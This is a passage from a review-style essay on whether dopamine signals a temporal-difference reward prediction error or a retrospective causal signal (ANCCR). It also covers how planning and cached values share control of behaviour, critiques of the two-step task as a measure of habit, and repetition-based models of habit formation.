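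Steinberg and colleagues designed a more specific test in 2013, based on an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, and a light is then added to the tone, the rat learns little about the light. According to the error theory, the tone already predicts the sugar, so there is no error to learn from. The researchers created an artificial error by activating dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, and the rats then learned about the added cue.

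### Is it the error of a Q-learner?

In these experiments the animals learned the value of cues, whereas a Q-learner keeps a value for each action. The difference matters when an animal has a choice. Suppose two levers appear, worth 0.75 and 0.25, and the animal is about to press the worse one. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so the error when the levers appear should reflect 0.75. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the action the animal will take, so the error should reflect 0.25.

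Two experiments gave opposite results on whether the dopamine response reflects the value of the chosen option or of the best one available. Morris and colleagues (2006) let monkeys choose between pictures associated with different probabilities of juice. The dopamine response to a pair of pictures matched the value of the one the monkey then chose, as in SARSA. Roesch and colleagues (2007) had rats choose between two wells, one of which gave a larger or an earlier reward. The response matched the value of the better option even when the rat then went to the other well, as in Q-learning. The experiments differed in species and task, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Both algorithms are model-free and cache values, so either result is consistent with the general theory of habit. But it is uncertain whether the dopamine response matches the specific algorithm that Leibo and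 colleagues used.

### Looking back from the reward

A more radical challenge came from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argued that dopamine does not signal a temporal-difference error. Animals encounter countless sounds and smells, and predicting what will follow each one takes a lot of work. Rewards are rarer, so an animal can instead wait for a reward and then search its memory for what came before. Jeong and colleagues call their model of this process ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

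In this model, the animal keeps a fading memory of recent events. Whenever a reward arrives, the animal checks whether a given cue is in that memory, and over time it learns what share of rewards the cue preceded. It compares this share with what it would expect by chance, because a tone that sounds all day will precede every reward without causing any. It then converts the backward association into a forward prediction using Bayes' rule:

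P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

For example, suppose a tone sounds 100 times and ten rewards arrive, each just after a tone. Every reward had a tone before it, so P(cue | reward) is 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so P(reward | cue) is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

If the association is strong enough, the animal concludes that the tone causes the reward, and the tone's own causes become worth learning. According to ANCCR, dopamine signals that the current event is one whose causes are worth learning. Simulations of the model reproduce the burst at an unexpected reward, its appearance at the cue, the dip when a reward fails to arrive and Steinberg's blocking result. Those findings therefore do not distinguish between the two theories.

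Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice in situations where the theories' predictions differ. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum where the evidence for a temporal-difference error was strongest. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. A temporal-difference error should be largest for the first drops and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in all eight mice. The mice had licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop, so they were not just slow to discover that they liked it.

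In another test, sugar always arrived about three seconds after a tone, but the tones came at random, so a second tone sometimes sounded before the first tone's sugar had arrived. In standard temporal-difference models, the second tone starts a new trial, which means the first trial ended without a reward. The error should therefore be negative, but the mice's dopamine went up.

Jeong and colleagues also taught mice that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, while suppressing dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived. In their simulations, a temporal-difference learner could not learn to expect the sugar under these conditions, but every mouse did.

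The two sides disagree even about what happens in ordinary conditioning. In the worked example, the error moves back from the juice to the tone through the delay between them. In 2022, Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift of this kind in dopamine signals in mice. Jeong and colleagues found no such shift in their mice, only a response to the cue that grew over trials.

Some of the eleven tests are weaker than others. In one, dopamine responses to the cue appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation. Jeong and colleagues counted this against temporal-difference learning on the grounds that the theory uses one value to explain both. But Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that the algorithm doesn't specify what drives an animal's response, so the common view that licking reflects value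 is an added assumption. Jeong and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out every temporal-difference model, since theorists can make different assumptions about which situations the animal distinguishes.

### Fewer trials, further apart

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, tested what ANCCR implies about the speed of learning. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received sugar water. Trials were about 60 seconds apart for one group, which allowed 50 trials a day, and about 600 seconds apart for the other, which allowed six.

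The mice with the longer gaps began to lick in anticipation after 8.8 trials on average, compared with 94 for the others. Both groups needed about the same total training time, so leaving out nine trials in every ten did not delay learning. Dopamine responses to the tone showed the same pattern, appearing after 3.6 trials in the mice with the longer gaps and 36 in the others.

ANCCR explains this through Bayes' rule. The animal updates P(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, but it updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. To combine them correctly, it has to estimate them over the same period. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one must therefore change the estimate ten times as much. In temporal-difference learning, the learning rate α can take any value, so the theory is compatible with faster learning when the gaps between rewards are longer, but does not predict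 it.

Burke and colleagues tested several other explanations. Mice with 60-second gaps but only six trials a day still learned slowly, so the advantage of longer gaps didn't come from fresh appetite or from having more nights between trials. When only half the tones led to sugar, which doubled the time between rewards but not between tones, mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as when every tone led to sugar. The rule has limits. With an hour between trials, mice took 3.6 trials to learn, while exact proportionality would predict 1.3.

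The best ordinary temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tried fitted the behaviour far worse than ANCCR. A version whose learning rate they set by hand in proportion to the time between rewards came much closer, with about 6 per cent of ANCCR's statistical weight, but it still needed more total training time when rewards were further apart. So the result is mainly evidence that temporal-difference theory's account of learning speed is incomplete, and is weaker evidence against the error signal itself.

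The timing of the dips is more direct evidence. In the worked example, the delay is worth 0.5 after one trial, while the tone is still worth 0. If the juice failed to arrive on the second trial, there would already be a dip of −0.5, although the tone would not yet have any effect. Standard temporal-difference learning therefore predicts that the dip appears no later than the response to the cue. In six mice that received sugar after half of the tones, the response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip emerged only after about 107.

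Dips are smaller than bursts and so harder to detect, but this probably doesn't fully explain why the dip developed later. The response to the tone had reached 95 per cent of its final size before the dip reached half of its final size. ANCCR predicts this order because a missing reward means nothing to an animal until it has learned that the cue causes reward. Burke and colleagues accept that a modified temporal-difference model might also fit, if the animal first learned that the cue predicts the reward and only then learned when to expect it.

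Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that animals learn from a cue to the extent that it reduces their uncertainty about when a reward will come. This theory also ties learning to time, but it does not rely on looking backward. In their experiments, rats received food only in the gaps between tones. The rats learned this faster when the tones were longer, and more slowly when the gaps were longer and contained more food. Burke and colleagues object that theories of this type predict that animals need the same number of rewards to learn when only half the tones are followed by a reward, whereas their mice needed half as many.

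### What counts as the animal's situation

Supporters of temporal-difference learning reply that its critics' tests assume too simple a description of the animal's situation. The error depends on V(now), which depends on what the animal takes its current situation to be. In a 2024 review, Gershman and colleagues argued that a suitably generalised prediction error can explain much of the evidence that seems to contradict the theory, although they accept that some findings may need a different explanation.

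One of their cases is the "ramp", a steady rise in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward. This seems puzzling because learning should remove any error the animal can predict. Some theorists suggest that the animal is unsure how close the reward is and keeps correcting its estimate as it approaches. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found ramps in mice when trials were about 8 seconds apart but not when they were about 55 seconds apart, as simulations of ANCCR had predicted. The ramps also required a tone whose pitch changed as the reward came closer. Any explanation based on uncertainty must also account for the effect of the gap between trials.

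Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the theories directly against each other. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75 per cent of the time. One group then received extra water without warning on previously blank trials. Another group received the same amount of extra water, but it came after a new odour, C. In both groups half of all rewards now came after odour A, so a simple backward-looking measure gives the same result for both.

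The mice licked less in response to odour A only if the extra water came without warning. The dopamine response to the odour also fell more in the group given unannounced water. Temporal-difference learning can explain this because the error at odour A is the value of the odour minus the value of waiting just before it. If the odour is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.1, the error is 0.6. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.3. When odour C announces the extra water, the water never directly follows waiting, so the value of waiting rises less.

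However, this explanation works only with the right assumptions about the gap between trials. The model predicts no change in either group if the gap has no value, and a similar fall in both if the mice time the gap perfectly. Qian and colleagues got the best fit from a model in which a mouse is unsure whether it is early or late in the gap, and grows more confident over time that a trial is about to start. They designed that model by hand, so a critic could object that temporal-difference learning can be made to fit anything. But they also trained recurrent neural networks, which have a memory of past inputs, on the same odours and rewards. The networks developed a similar representation of the gap by learning only from the temporal-difference error.

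This result supports the temporal-difference account of dopamine but makes it harder to call the mice model-free. An animal that estimates where it is in a sequence of events knows something about the structure of its task, even if it uses cached values for each point in the sequence.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues replied in January 2026, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, that Qian's mice had probably treated odours A and C as similar. If so, every reward still followed a familiar kind of cue when odour C came before the extra water, and this protected the association with odour A. In support, they point out that the mice learned to respond to odour C unusually quickly.

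They also reported a new experiment in which mice first learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking in response. Another group also heard tone A without sugar, but mixed with trials of tone B, some of which were rewarded. After a phase in which neither tone led to sugar, both did again. The first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second took about as long as they had the first time, and 40 per cent of them never relearned it.

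ANCCR predicts this because the memory that tone A comes before sugar can change only when sugar arrives. So tone A without sugar leaves that memory intact, while sugar without tone A weakens it. A network like the one Qian and colleagues used did not reproduce the difference between the groups.

A rival explanation is that animals infer hidden changes of context. The first group would have kept the old memory because they inferred a new context, while the second group would have overwritten it because the rewarded trials of tone B led them to think the old context still applied. To test this, Jeong and colleagues gave a further group five days of tone A without sugar before introducing tone B with sugar. These mice had good reason to infer a new context before they heard tone B, yet like the second group, they were slow to relearn tone A. In another experiment, silencing dopamine neurons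 when sugar arrived after tone B preserved the memory of tone A.

I don't think Qian's experiment clearly favours either theory, because assuming that mice confuse two odours adds as much to ANCCR as assuming uncertainty about the gap adds to temporal-difference learning. The experiment with separate days is harder to explain with temporal-difference learning, which gives no obvious reason why sugar after tone B should damage what a mouse knows about tone A. But most direct tests of ANCCR come from Namboodiri's laboratory, and this one needs to be repeated elsewhere.

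### Errors about events with no value

Other experiments cast doubt on whether the signal concerns only value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played pairs of neutral sounds to 14 rats, with A always followed by B and C by D. The rats received no food at this stage, so any value prediction error should have been zero throughout.

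At first, dopamine rose in response to all four sounds, and the response faded as they became familiar. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, had found a similar decline in mice that heard neutral cues repeatedly. Novelty alone could explain this decline, but in Costa's rats the response faded faster and further for B and D, the sounds that the rats could predict. When the experimenters reversed the order for five other rats, so that B and D came first, the response to these sounds returned at once, although they were no longer new. Dopamine also rose again in six more rats that heard the pairs with their second sounds swapped, so they must have expected a particular sound and not just any second sound.

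Costa and colleagues think the sounds were not rewarding in themselves, because the response to A and C should then have grown with training, as the response to a food cue does. When the rats later learned that B led to food, dopamine in the same places showed the usual reward prediction error. In the final test, control rats checked the food port more often for A than for C, though neither had ever come before food. They had apparently combined the facts that A leads to B and that B leads to food, which requires a model. However, these rats' dopamine responses to A and C were about the same, which does not fit this explanation.

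Stimulation experiments suggest that the brain uses dopamine to learn such facts. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned relations between events, with and without reward. If a burst of dopamine adds to a cached value, the cue before it should have become valuable. It did not in any of the three experiments. The rats instead learned what followed the cue. Niv, a co-author, had also helped propose the model-free theory of habit.

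This seems to conflict with the finding that mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Sharpe and colleagues respond that earlier stimulation studies generally did not test learning under conditions where a prediction error would occur naturally. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, also concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal. They presented a cue just after a reward and found that silencing dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue prevented animals from learning how the two were related.

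Some theorists have tried to keep the reward prediction error by splitting it into channels, each for a different feature of a reward. This could explain why, in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, rats' dopamine response to a cue fell when the particular reward it predicted also began to arrive at other times. It does less to explain Costa's first phase, which had no rewards to divide into features.

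### From predicting reward to acting from habit

Even if temporal-difference learning survives all these challenges, most of the evidence for it comes from passive conditioning, in which a cue leads to a reward whatever the animal does. A mouse that licks before the sugar arrives has learned to expect sugar, but licking early doesn't earn it. The theory of habit requires an error that changes the value of an action, such as pressing a lever. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* similarly criticizes much of the research for using simple tasks in which the experimenter fixes the probability and size of rewards, whereas animals outside the laboratory must learn how outcomes depend on their own actions.

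Most of the recordings also come from the wrong region to settle questions about habit. Jeong, Burke and Qian all measured dopamine in the lower striatum, whereas Yin and colleagues' lesions linked habits to the dorsolateral striatum. Costa and colleagues recorded in the dorsomedial striatum and found a weaker and slower reward prediction error, but rats with damage to that region still formed habits. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine appears to signal an error about the animal's actions regardless of reward, which would fit a habit that stores no value.

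Even a clear reward prediction error in the right place would not be enough to show that behaviour is model-free, because goal-directed animals need to learn values too. A rat that presses a lever because it expects a pellet has to know how good pellets are, and it could learn this from a reward prediction error. If Sharpe and Costa are right, dopamine also helps to build the model the rat uses to predict what the lever does. We therefore can't tell from a dopamine burst during training whether the rat will stop pressing once pellets make it ill.

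## How planning and cached values share control of behaviour

A rat may have both a model of what its lever does and a cached value for pressing it, and the two can disagree. In 2005 Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain then acts on whichever estimate it is more certain of. They wanted this rule to explain why rats respond to devaluation after short training but not after long training, which Q-learning alone cannot explain.

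### Acting on the more certain estimate

Both controllers in the theory estimate the probability that an action will eventually bring a reward, and each tracks the variance of its estimate as a measure of uncertainty. For each action, the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance, and the higher that estimate is, the more often the animal takes the action. The variance reflects ignorance of the reward probability, not the randomness of the reward itself. If a lever delivers a reward at random half the time, a controller that has learned this probability exactly has no uncertainty.

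The model makes better use of limited experience than the cache does. When a rat finds food in the tray, its model immediately implies that pressing the lever is worthwhile too, while the cached value of pressing doesn't change until the rat presses again. But calculating a value from the model requires a search that brains can only approximate, so Daw and colleagues assume that each step adds some noise, while looking up a cached value adds none. Both controllers also allow for the possibility that the world has changed by gradually discounting old experience, so neither ever becomes fully certain. This affects the cache more because it learns less from each experience.

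The variances below are invented, but they follow the pattern of Daw and colleagues' simulations. Each step of search adds 0.004 to the variance. Evaluating a press takes two steps, and evaluating a visit to the tray takes one.

| Action | Variance of cached value | Variance of model's value (ignorance + noise) | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, early in training | 0.040 | 0.020 + 0.008 = 0.028 | Model |
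| Press, after long training | 0.010 | 0.005 + 0.008 = 0.013 | Cache |
| Tray visit, after long training | 0.010 | 0.005 + 0.004 = 0.009 | Model |
| Press, after long training with two levers and two foods | 0.020 | 0.010 + 0.008 = 0.018 | Model |

With practice, both controllers' estimates become less uncertain, but the noise in the model's search stays the same. Eventually that noise outweighs the model's advantage, and the cached value comes to control lever pressing. The tray is only one step from the food, so the model controls responses there for longer, and permanently in these simulations. Rats with two levers and two foods have less recent experience of each lever, which continues to favour the model. It is less clear why Holland's rats formed habits when two levers earned the same food, since they also had to divide their experience between levers.

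The evidence about closeness to reward is thin. In one experiment, overtrained rats kept pressing the lever for a devalued food but visited the food tray less. The drop in visits was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled three groups of rats, two of which had brain lesions. Daw and colleagues themselves call this part of the evidence "perhaps less persuasive". The shift to habit also depends on the assumed noise in planning, because without it the estimates from planning would remain more certain than the cached values however long training lasted.

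Some actions become sensitive to devaluation only after the animal has tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the animal must learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the food instead makes the model more certain, so that it can regain control from the cache. If so, animals whose caching system has been destroyed should not need to taste the food first, a prediction that sets the theory apart.

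Daw and colleagues note that a planner could search a few steps ahead and then use cached values for the steps after that. Its choices would be partly model-based and partly model-free, so they would respond to some changes in the world but not to others.

### Weighing the gain from planning against its effort

In the 2005 theory, planning is unreliable but takes no effort. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), Kool, Cushman and Gershman propose that the brain records how much reward it earns under each controller and subtracts a penalty from the planner's total, because planning takes time and attention that could go to something else. Suppose planning earns 60 pence a trial, cached values earn 50, and the penalty for planning is 5 pence. Planning earns 10 pence more, so it is worth the effort. If all rewards shrink to a tenth but the penalty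 stays the same, planning earns only 1 penny more and is no longer worth the effort.

Some of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which people choose between an easy and a demanding task. They tend to avoid the demanding one but will do it for more money, which shows that mental effort is unpleasant enough to affect choices. To test whether people weigh this effort against the benefits of planning, researchers need to measure how much someone is planning from moment to moment. A devaluation test can't measure this because it comes after training and usually happens only once.

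### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task for this purpose. Seventeen people played 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and to a green screen 30 per cent of the time, and B did the reverse. The players knew that each symbol usually led to one of the screens, but had to find out which. On each screen they chose between two more symbols, which either paid money or didn't. The chances of payment drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the players had to keep learning.

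Rounds with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose every option starts with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. A player chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the green screen, picks a symbol there and wins a coin worth 1. A model-free learner credits the choice that preceded the coin, so the value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. B stays at 0.5, so the player chooses A again.

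A model-based learner concludes instead that the green screen has become a better place to be. The value of the winning symbol there rises to 0.75, while the blue screen's symbols stay at 0.5. The player then works out the first choices from the transitions:

Value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

B is now the better choice because it usually leads to green. By the same reasoning, the predictions reverse after a rare transition without a reward.

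| Last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

The simplest form of Q-learning would not produce the model-free column, because it updates the value of A when the green screen appears. The coin has not arrived yet, so green is still worth 0.5. For the coin to affect A directly, the learner needs an *eligibility trace*, a short-lived memory of its recent choices. The model-free rule in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* includes one. The task therefore tests for one kind of model-free learner, and a player who does not show its pattern might still be using another kind.

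People showed a mixture of model-free and model-based behaviour. They repeated their first choice more often after a reward, as the model-free learner would, but the effect of the reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that averaged the two kinds of value, the typical player gave 61 per cent of the weight to model-free values and 39 per cent to model-based ones. In the 2005 theory, by contrast, the more certain controller takes over completely. The 2011 analysis treated the balance as fixed for each person, so it measures the result of arbitration but does not show how the brain reaches it.

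In brain scans taken during the task, activity in the lower striatum seemed to reflect model-based predictions as well as model-free ones, although researchers had expected a purely model-free prediction error there. In later analyses, researchers attributed this finding to flaws in the method and found no model-free error in that region. The original finding led Daw and colleagues to suggest that a planner's predictions could train cached values, which could later guide behaviour without planning. This idea does not depend on the finding being correct.

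Researchers also used the task to study what shifts the balance between planning and cached values. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which players showed almost no sign of model-based choice in rounds where they had to hold two numbers in mind. Disrupting the right side of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses also made people more model-free. Both results fit the idea that planning draws on limited mental resources, but neither shows that people weigh the effort of planning against its benefit.

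The original task is poorly suited to detecting such weighing, because planning in it earns nothing extra. Kool and colleagues simulated players across the whole range from model-free to model-based and found no systematic difference in their winnings. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, changing the size of the rewards or the difficulty of planning shifts the balance in newer versions of the task, but not in the original. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn from the task itself how much to plan, and found that people became more model-based where the environment required it, as the cost-benefit theory predicts. However, there is evidence that clearer instructions make people more model-based while reducing their mental effort, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that planning takes more effort.

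### Do two-step scores measure habit?

The two-step task became popular partly because it seemed to measure habit without having to devalue an outcome. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) describes it as "widely considered as a gold standard measure" of model-based and model-free learning. If model-free learning builds habits, people with high model-free scores should be the ones who keep working for an outcome after it has lost its value.

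In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this by combining the two methods. Ninety people alternated between two versions of the task, one for gold coins and one for silver, and each choice cost them a cent. After 200 rounds they learned that their container for one kind of coin was full, so any more of those coins would be worthless. They then played 20 more rounds without seeing the results.

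Gillan and colleagues scored each person by subtracting responses for worthless coins from responses for valuable ones, with a maximum score of ten. The score was about 1.3 higher for each standard deviation increase in model-based learning. It was only 0.2 higher for each standard deviation increase in model-free learning, which could easily be due to chance, whereas the habit theory predicts a lower score. When people could collect coins freely, they took about five valuable ones and fewer than one worthless one, so most had understood which coins had lost their value.

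In the first experiment, the border on the screen showed which coin was at stake, so people could have worked out that responding was pointless without using anything they had learned from their choices. In a second experiment, 95 people played a single game in which one of the two possible second screens paid gold and the other silver. To avoid the worthless coin, they had to know which first choice usually led to it. Again, model-based scores predicted who adjusted, and model-free scores did not.

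Gillan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the missing correlation. Habit might be everyone's default, with people differing mainly in how well they override it by planning. Model-free and model-based learning might also be two ends of one scale, which the model-based score measures better. Or model-free learning might have nothing to do with habit. The first explanation would preserve the idea of a habit system but not the claim about what it contains, since a default that planning overrides could just as well consist of links between situations and responses.

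Gera and colleagues had players of their phone game do the two-step task afterwards. Players with higher model-free scores adjusted better when their warehouse was full, while model-based scores did not predict how well players adjusted. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the model-free score measured habit. The length of training did not change the relationship, although longer training should turn model-free values into habits. The result is tentative because the analysis was not planned in advance. Gera and colleagues suggest that motivation may explain it, since keen players may both respond more strongly to reward and pay more attention to whether it is still available.

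The effects of practice on the two-step task also don't support treating model-free choice as habit. In the 2011 experiment, people's choices didn't become more model-free over time, though the changing rewards may have prevented this. In 2015 Economides and colleagues found that extended training made people more model-based, whereas overtrained rats become less sensitive to outcomes.

Noisy measurement could hide a real correlation, and Shahar and colleagues looked for ways to make the scores more stable by using reaction times as well as choices. But to explain the missing correlation, noise would have to affect the model-free score much more than the model-based one, which comes from the same choices and predicted devaluation in both of Gillan's experiments. Noise would not explain the reversed relationship that Gera found.

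Some researchers have nevertheless taken Gillan's result as support for the simple equation. Kool and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two-step task can account for the loss of sensitivity to devaluation after overtraining. But within each of Gillan's experiments, all participants had the same amount of training, so the experiments could not show the effect of overtraining.

### Players who plan with the wrong model

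Model-free scores fail to predict habits, perhaps for the simpler reason that they don't measure model-free learning. In 2019, Feher da Silva and Hare argued in *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners* that many players plan but misunderstand the game.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how researchers studying habits unexpectedly found that reward affected choice in ways that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They suspected that people were confused, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship that gave a reason for the rare transitions. They expected the story to reduce confusion, but not to remove almost all signs of model-free learning from their results.

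*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reports that simulated players who only planned looked like mixtures of model-based and model-free learners. Some of these players believed that a particular symbol was unlucky, and others learned at different speeds after common and rare transitions. A calculation shows how this difference in learning speed can make a planner look like a mixture. Suppose a player treats rare transitions as flukes and learns from what follows them at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.8. For simplicity, each second screen has only one symbol, with a starting value of 0.5.

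| Last round | New value of the screen visited | Value of first choice minus value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.9 | +0.16 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.6 | −0.04 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.4 | +0.04 |

The player uses the correct transitions every time and has no cached value for either first choice. Yet the first choice gains 0.06 after a reward and loses 0.06 without one, averaged over the two kinds of transition. This tendency to repeat rewarded choices would count as model-free learning under the standard analysis.

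Model-free learning can also be mistaken for planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that small changes to the task made purely model-free players produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning. So the same score can mean different things in two versions of the task.

The effect of the story instructions is less settled than the logical point. Feher da Silva and Hare tested 24 people on the carpet version and 21 on the spaceship version. When other researchers gave the carpet story to 59 people, they found the usual mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour, even after excluding everyone who failed a question about the rules. They also found a somewhat stronger model-free effect in a group whose symbols never changed places on the screen, so each symbol always went with the same movement. An association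 between a symbol and a movement would produce such a difference even if the player stored no values.

At the other extreme, some people get no explanation. Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?* covers an experiment by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues in which about 200 people had to discover the structure of a similar task for themselves. After three sessions, only a small minority had become model-based. The rest weren't necessarily model-free, because some may have been planning with a false idea of how the task worked. The two-step score compares people with a planner who knows the rules, so it can't always distinguish a player who has no model from one whose model is wrong.

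### Habits as sequences of actions

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine offered another explanation of apparently model-free choices. They proposed that a habit is a series of actions that practice has joined into a single unit. Someone who decides to tie a shoelace, for example, then makes the movements without deciding on each one. A planner chooses the whole sequence by its expected outcome, and the actions within it need no values of their own.

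Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how this could produce the model-free pattern. Suppose a player decides at the start to press left twice, whichever screen comes up in between. A rare transition occurs, but the player ignores it, and a picture of money appears. The picture is the same whatever route the player took, so the player learns only that "left, left" led to money, and repeats it. The first choice looks model-free, although the player used a model of where the sequence leads to choose it.

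Morris and Cushman realised that this works only if the player thinks of the task as having two endings, money and no money. They therefore replaced the single prize with amounts from −5 to 5. With eleven possible amounts, it is more natural to think of each route as having its own ending, whose value changes. Suppose a player chooses "right, left" and a rare transition leads to the ending that "left, left" usually reaches. If that ending pays well, someone who plans in sequences should switch to "left, left", while a model-free learner should still repeat the first choice, "right".

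In two experiments, people seemed sometimes to carry out action sequences chosen by planning and sometimes to repeat a single rewarded choice, as a model-free learner would. So people do use action sequences, but these don't account for all the behaviour in the two-step task that looks model-free. However, the new prizes do not rule out players with mistaken models. Morris and Cushman also leave open whether model-free learning is the right description of habit, and write that their results would need a new interpretation if it is not.

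Sequences readily explain why people finish a routine they have started, even when it no longer suits their purpose. It is harder to explain why an overtrained rat keeps starting a sequence that leads to food it dislikes, unless the sequence ends before the rat has evaluated it. Gera and colleagues had players press two parts of the screen in a fixed order, partly because they thought a sequence would more readily become a habit, but they had no single-action group for comparison.

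Balleine and Dezfouli also doubt that the two controllers compete, and point out that nobody knows whether the brain has an arbiter. Their evidence includes an experiment in which rats learned to alternate between two actions, each of which produced a different food. After the actions no longer produced food and the rats had stopped performing them, the experimenters gave the rats one of the foods for free. The rats resumed the action that normally followed that food, not the one that had produced it, even if the food had been devalued. In related experiments, devaluing an action's food made rats perform the action less vigorously but did not change which action they selected. It seems that a stimulus prompted the action and an expected outcome determined whether the rat carried it out, so a single lever press may be partly habitual and partly goal-directed.

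### Using "model-free" and "habit" as synonyms

Kool and colleagues call it a "central tenet" of the field that the goal-directed system learns with a model and the habit system learns without one. The claim about the goal-directed system has reasonable support in people, since Gillan's model-based scores predicted who would stop working for worthless coins, although Gera's did not. The claim about habits has very little support. Neither study found that people with higher model-free scores were more habitual, and critics have shown that these scores may reflect misunderstanding of the task or fixed sequences of actions.

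The difference matters outside the laboratory because psychiatrists use these ideas to explain compulsive behaviour. Gillan and colleagues cite evidence that people with compulsive disorders are less model-based than others but not more model-free. These scores show a weakness in planning, which might call for a different treatment than an excess of habit would. It is easy to misreport the weakness as an excess of habit if "model-free" is taken to mean "habitual".

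It would be more accurate to reserve "habit" for behaviour that has failed a test such as devaluation, and "model-free" for a way of learning that a researcher has shown or built. By that standard, Leibo and colleagues trained their agents with a model-free method, but nobody had shown that the agents had habits. The 2005 theory does not justify calling their behaviour habitual either. In that theory, an animal acts from habit when its cached value is more certain than the value it could work out from a model, and these agents had no model-based controller to supply the second value.

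## Habits formed by repetition rather than by reward

Thorndike's law of effect ties habits to reward. He also proposed a *law of exercise*, which holds that merely performing an action in a situation makes an animal more likely to repeat it there. According to *The Law of Recency*, these two laws underlie the two dominant accounts of how habits form. The cached-value theory is based on the law of effect. The rival account is based on the law of exercise, and it holds that a habit stores how often an animal has taken an action in a situation, not how good the action was.

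Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that many psychologists, from William James to present-day researchers such as Wendy Wood, have held that habits form by repetition rather than by reward. If these psychologists are right, habits may not need reinforcement learning of any kind.

### A running count of past actions

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned the idea into a computational model in *Habits without values* (2019). The model keeps a habit strength, H, for each action in each situation. Whenever the animal acts, the strength of the action it took moves towards 1, and the strengths of the other actions move towards 0:

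new H(taken) = H(taken) + α [ 1 − H(taken) ]

new H(other) = H(other) + α [ 0 − H(other) ]

As in Q-learning, α is the learning rate, but the rule has no term for reward. H is roughly the share of recent occasions on which the animal took that action. Perez and Dickinson's *h*, by contrast, depends on reward. If α is 0.1 and H starts at zero, H is 0.1 after one repetition, about 0.65 after ten and about 0.995 after fifty.

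Suppose a rat presses a lever fifty times and every press earns a pellet worth 1. If we ignore later rewards, Q(press) and H(press) take the same values throughout, so the two theories look identical during training. They differ once the pellets stop and the rat keeps pressing, and again if it then starts doing something else.

| | Q(press) | H(press) |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 presses, each earning a pellet | 0.995 | 0.995 |
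| After 10 more presses, without pellets | 0.347 | 0.998 |
| After 5 more occasions on which the rat grooms instead | 0.347 | 0.589 |

Each unrewarded press strengthens the habit of pressing, even though it lowers the cached value of pressing. If the animal grooms instead, the habit weakens but the cached value of pressing does not change, because Q-learning updates only the value of the action just taken.

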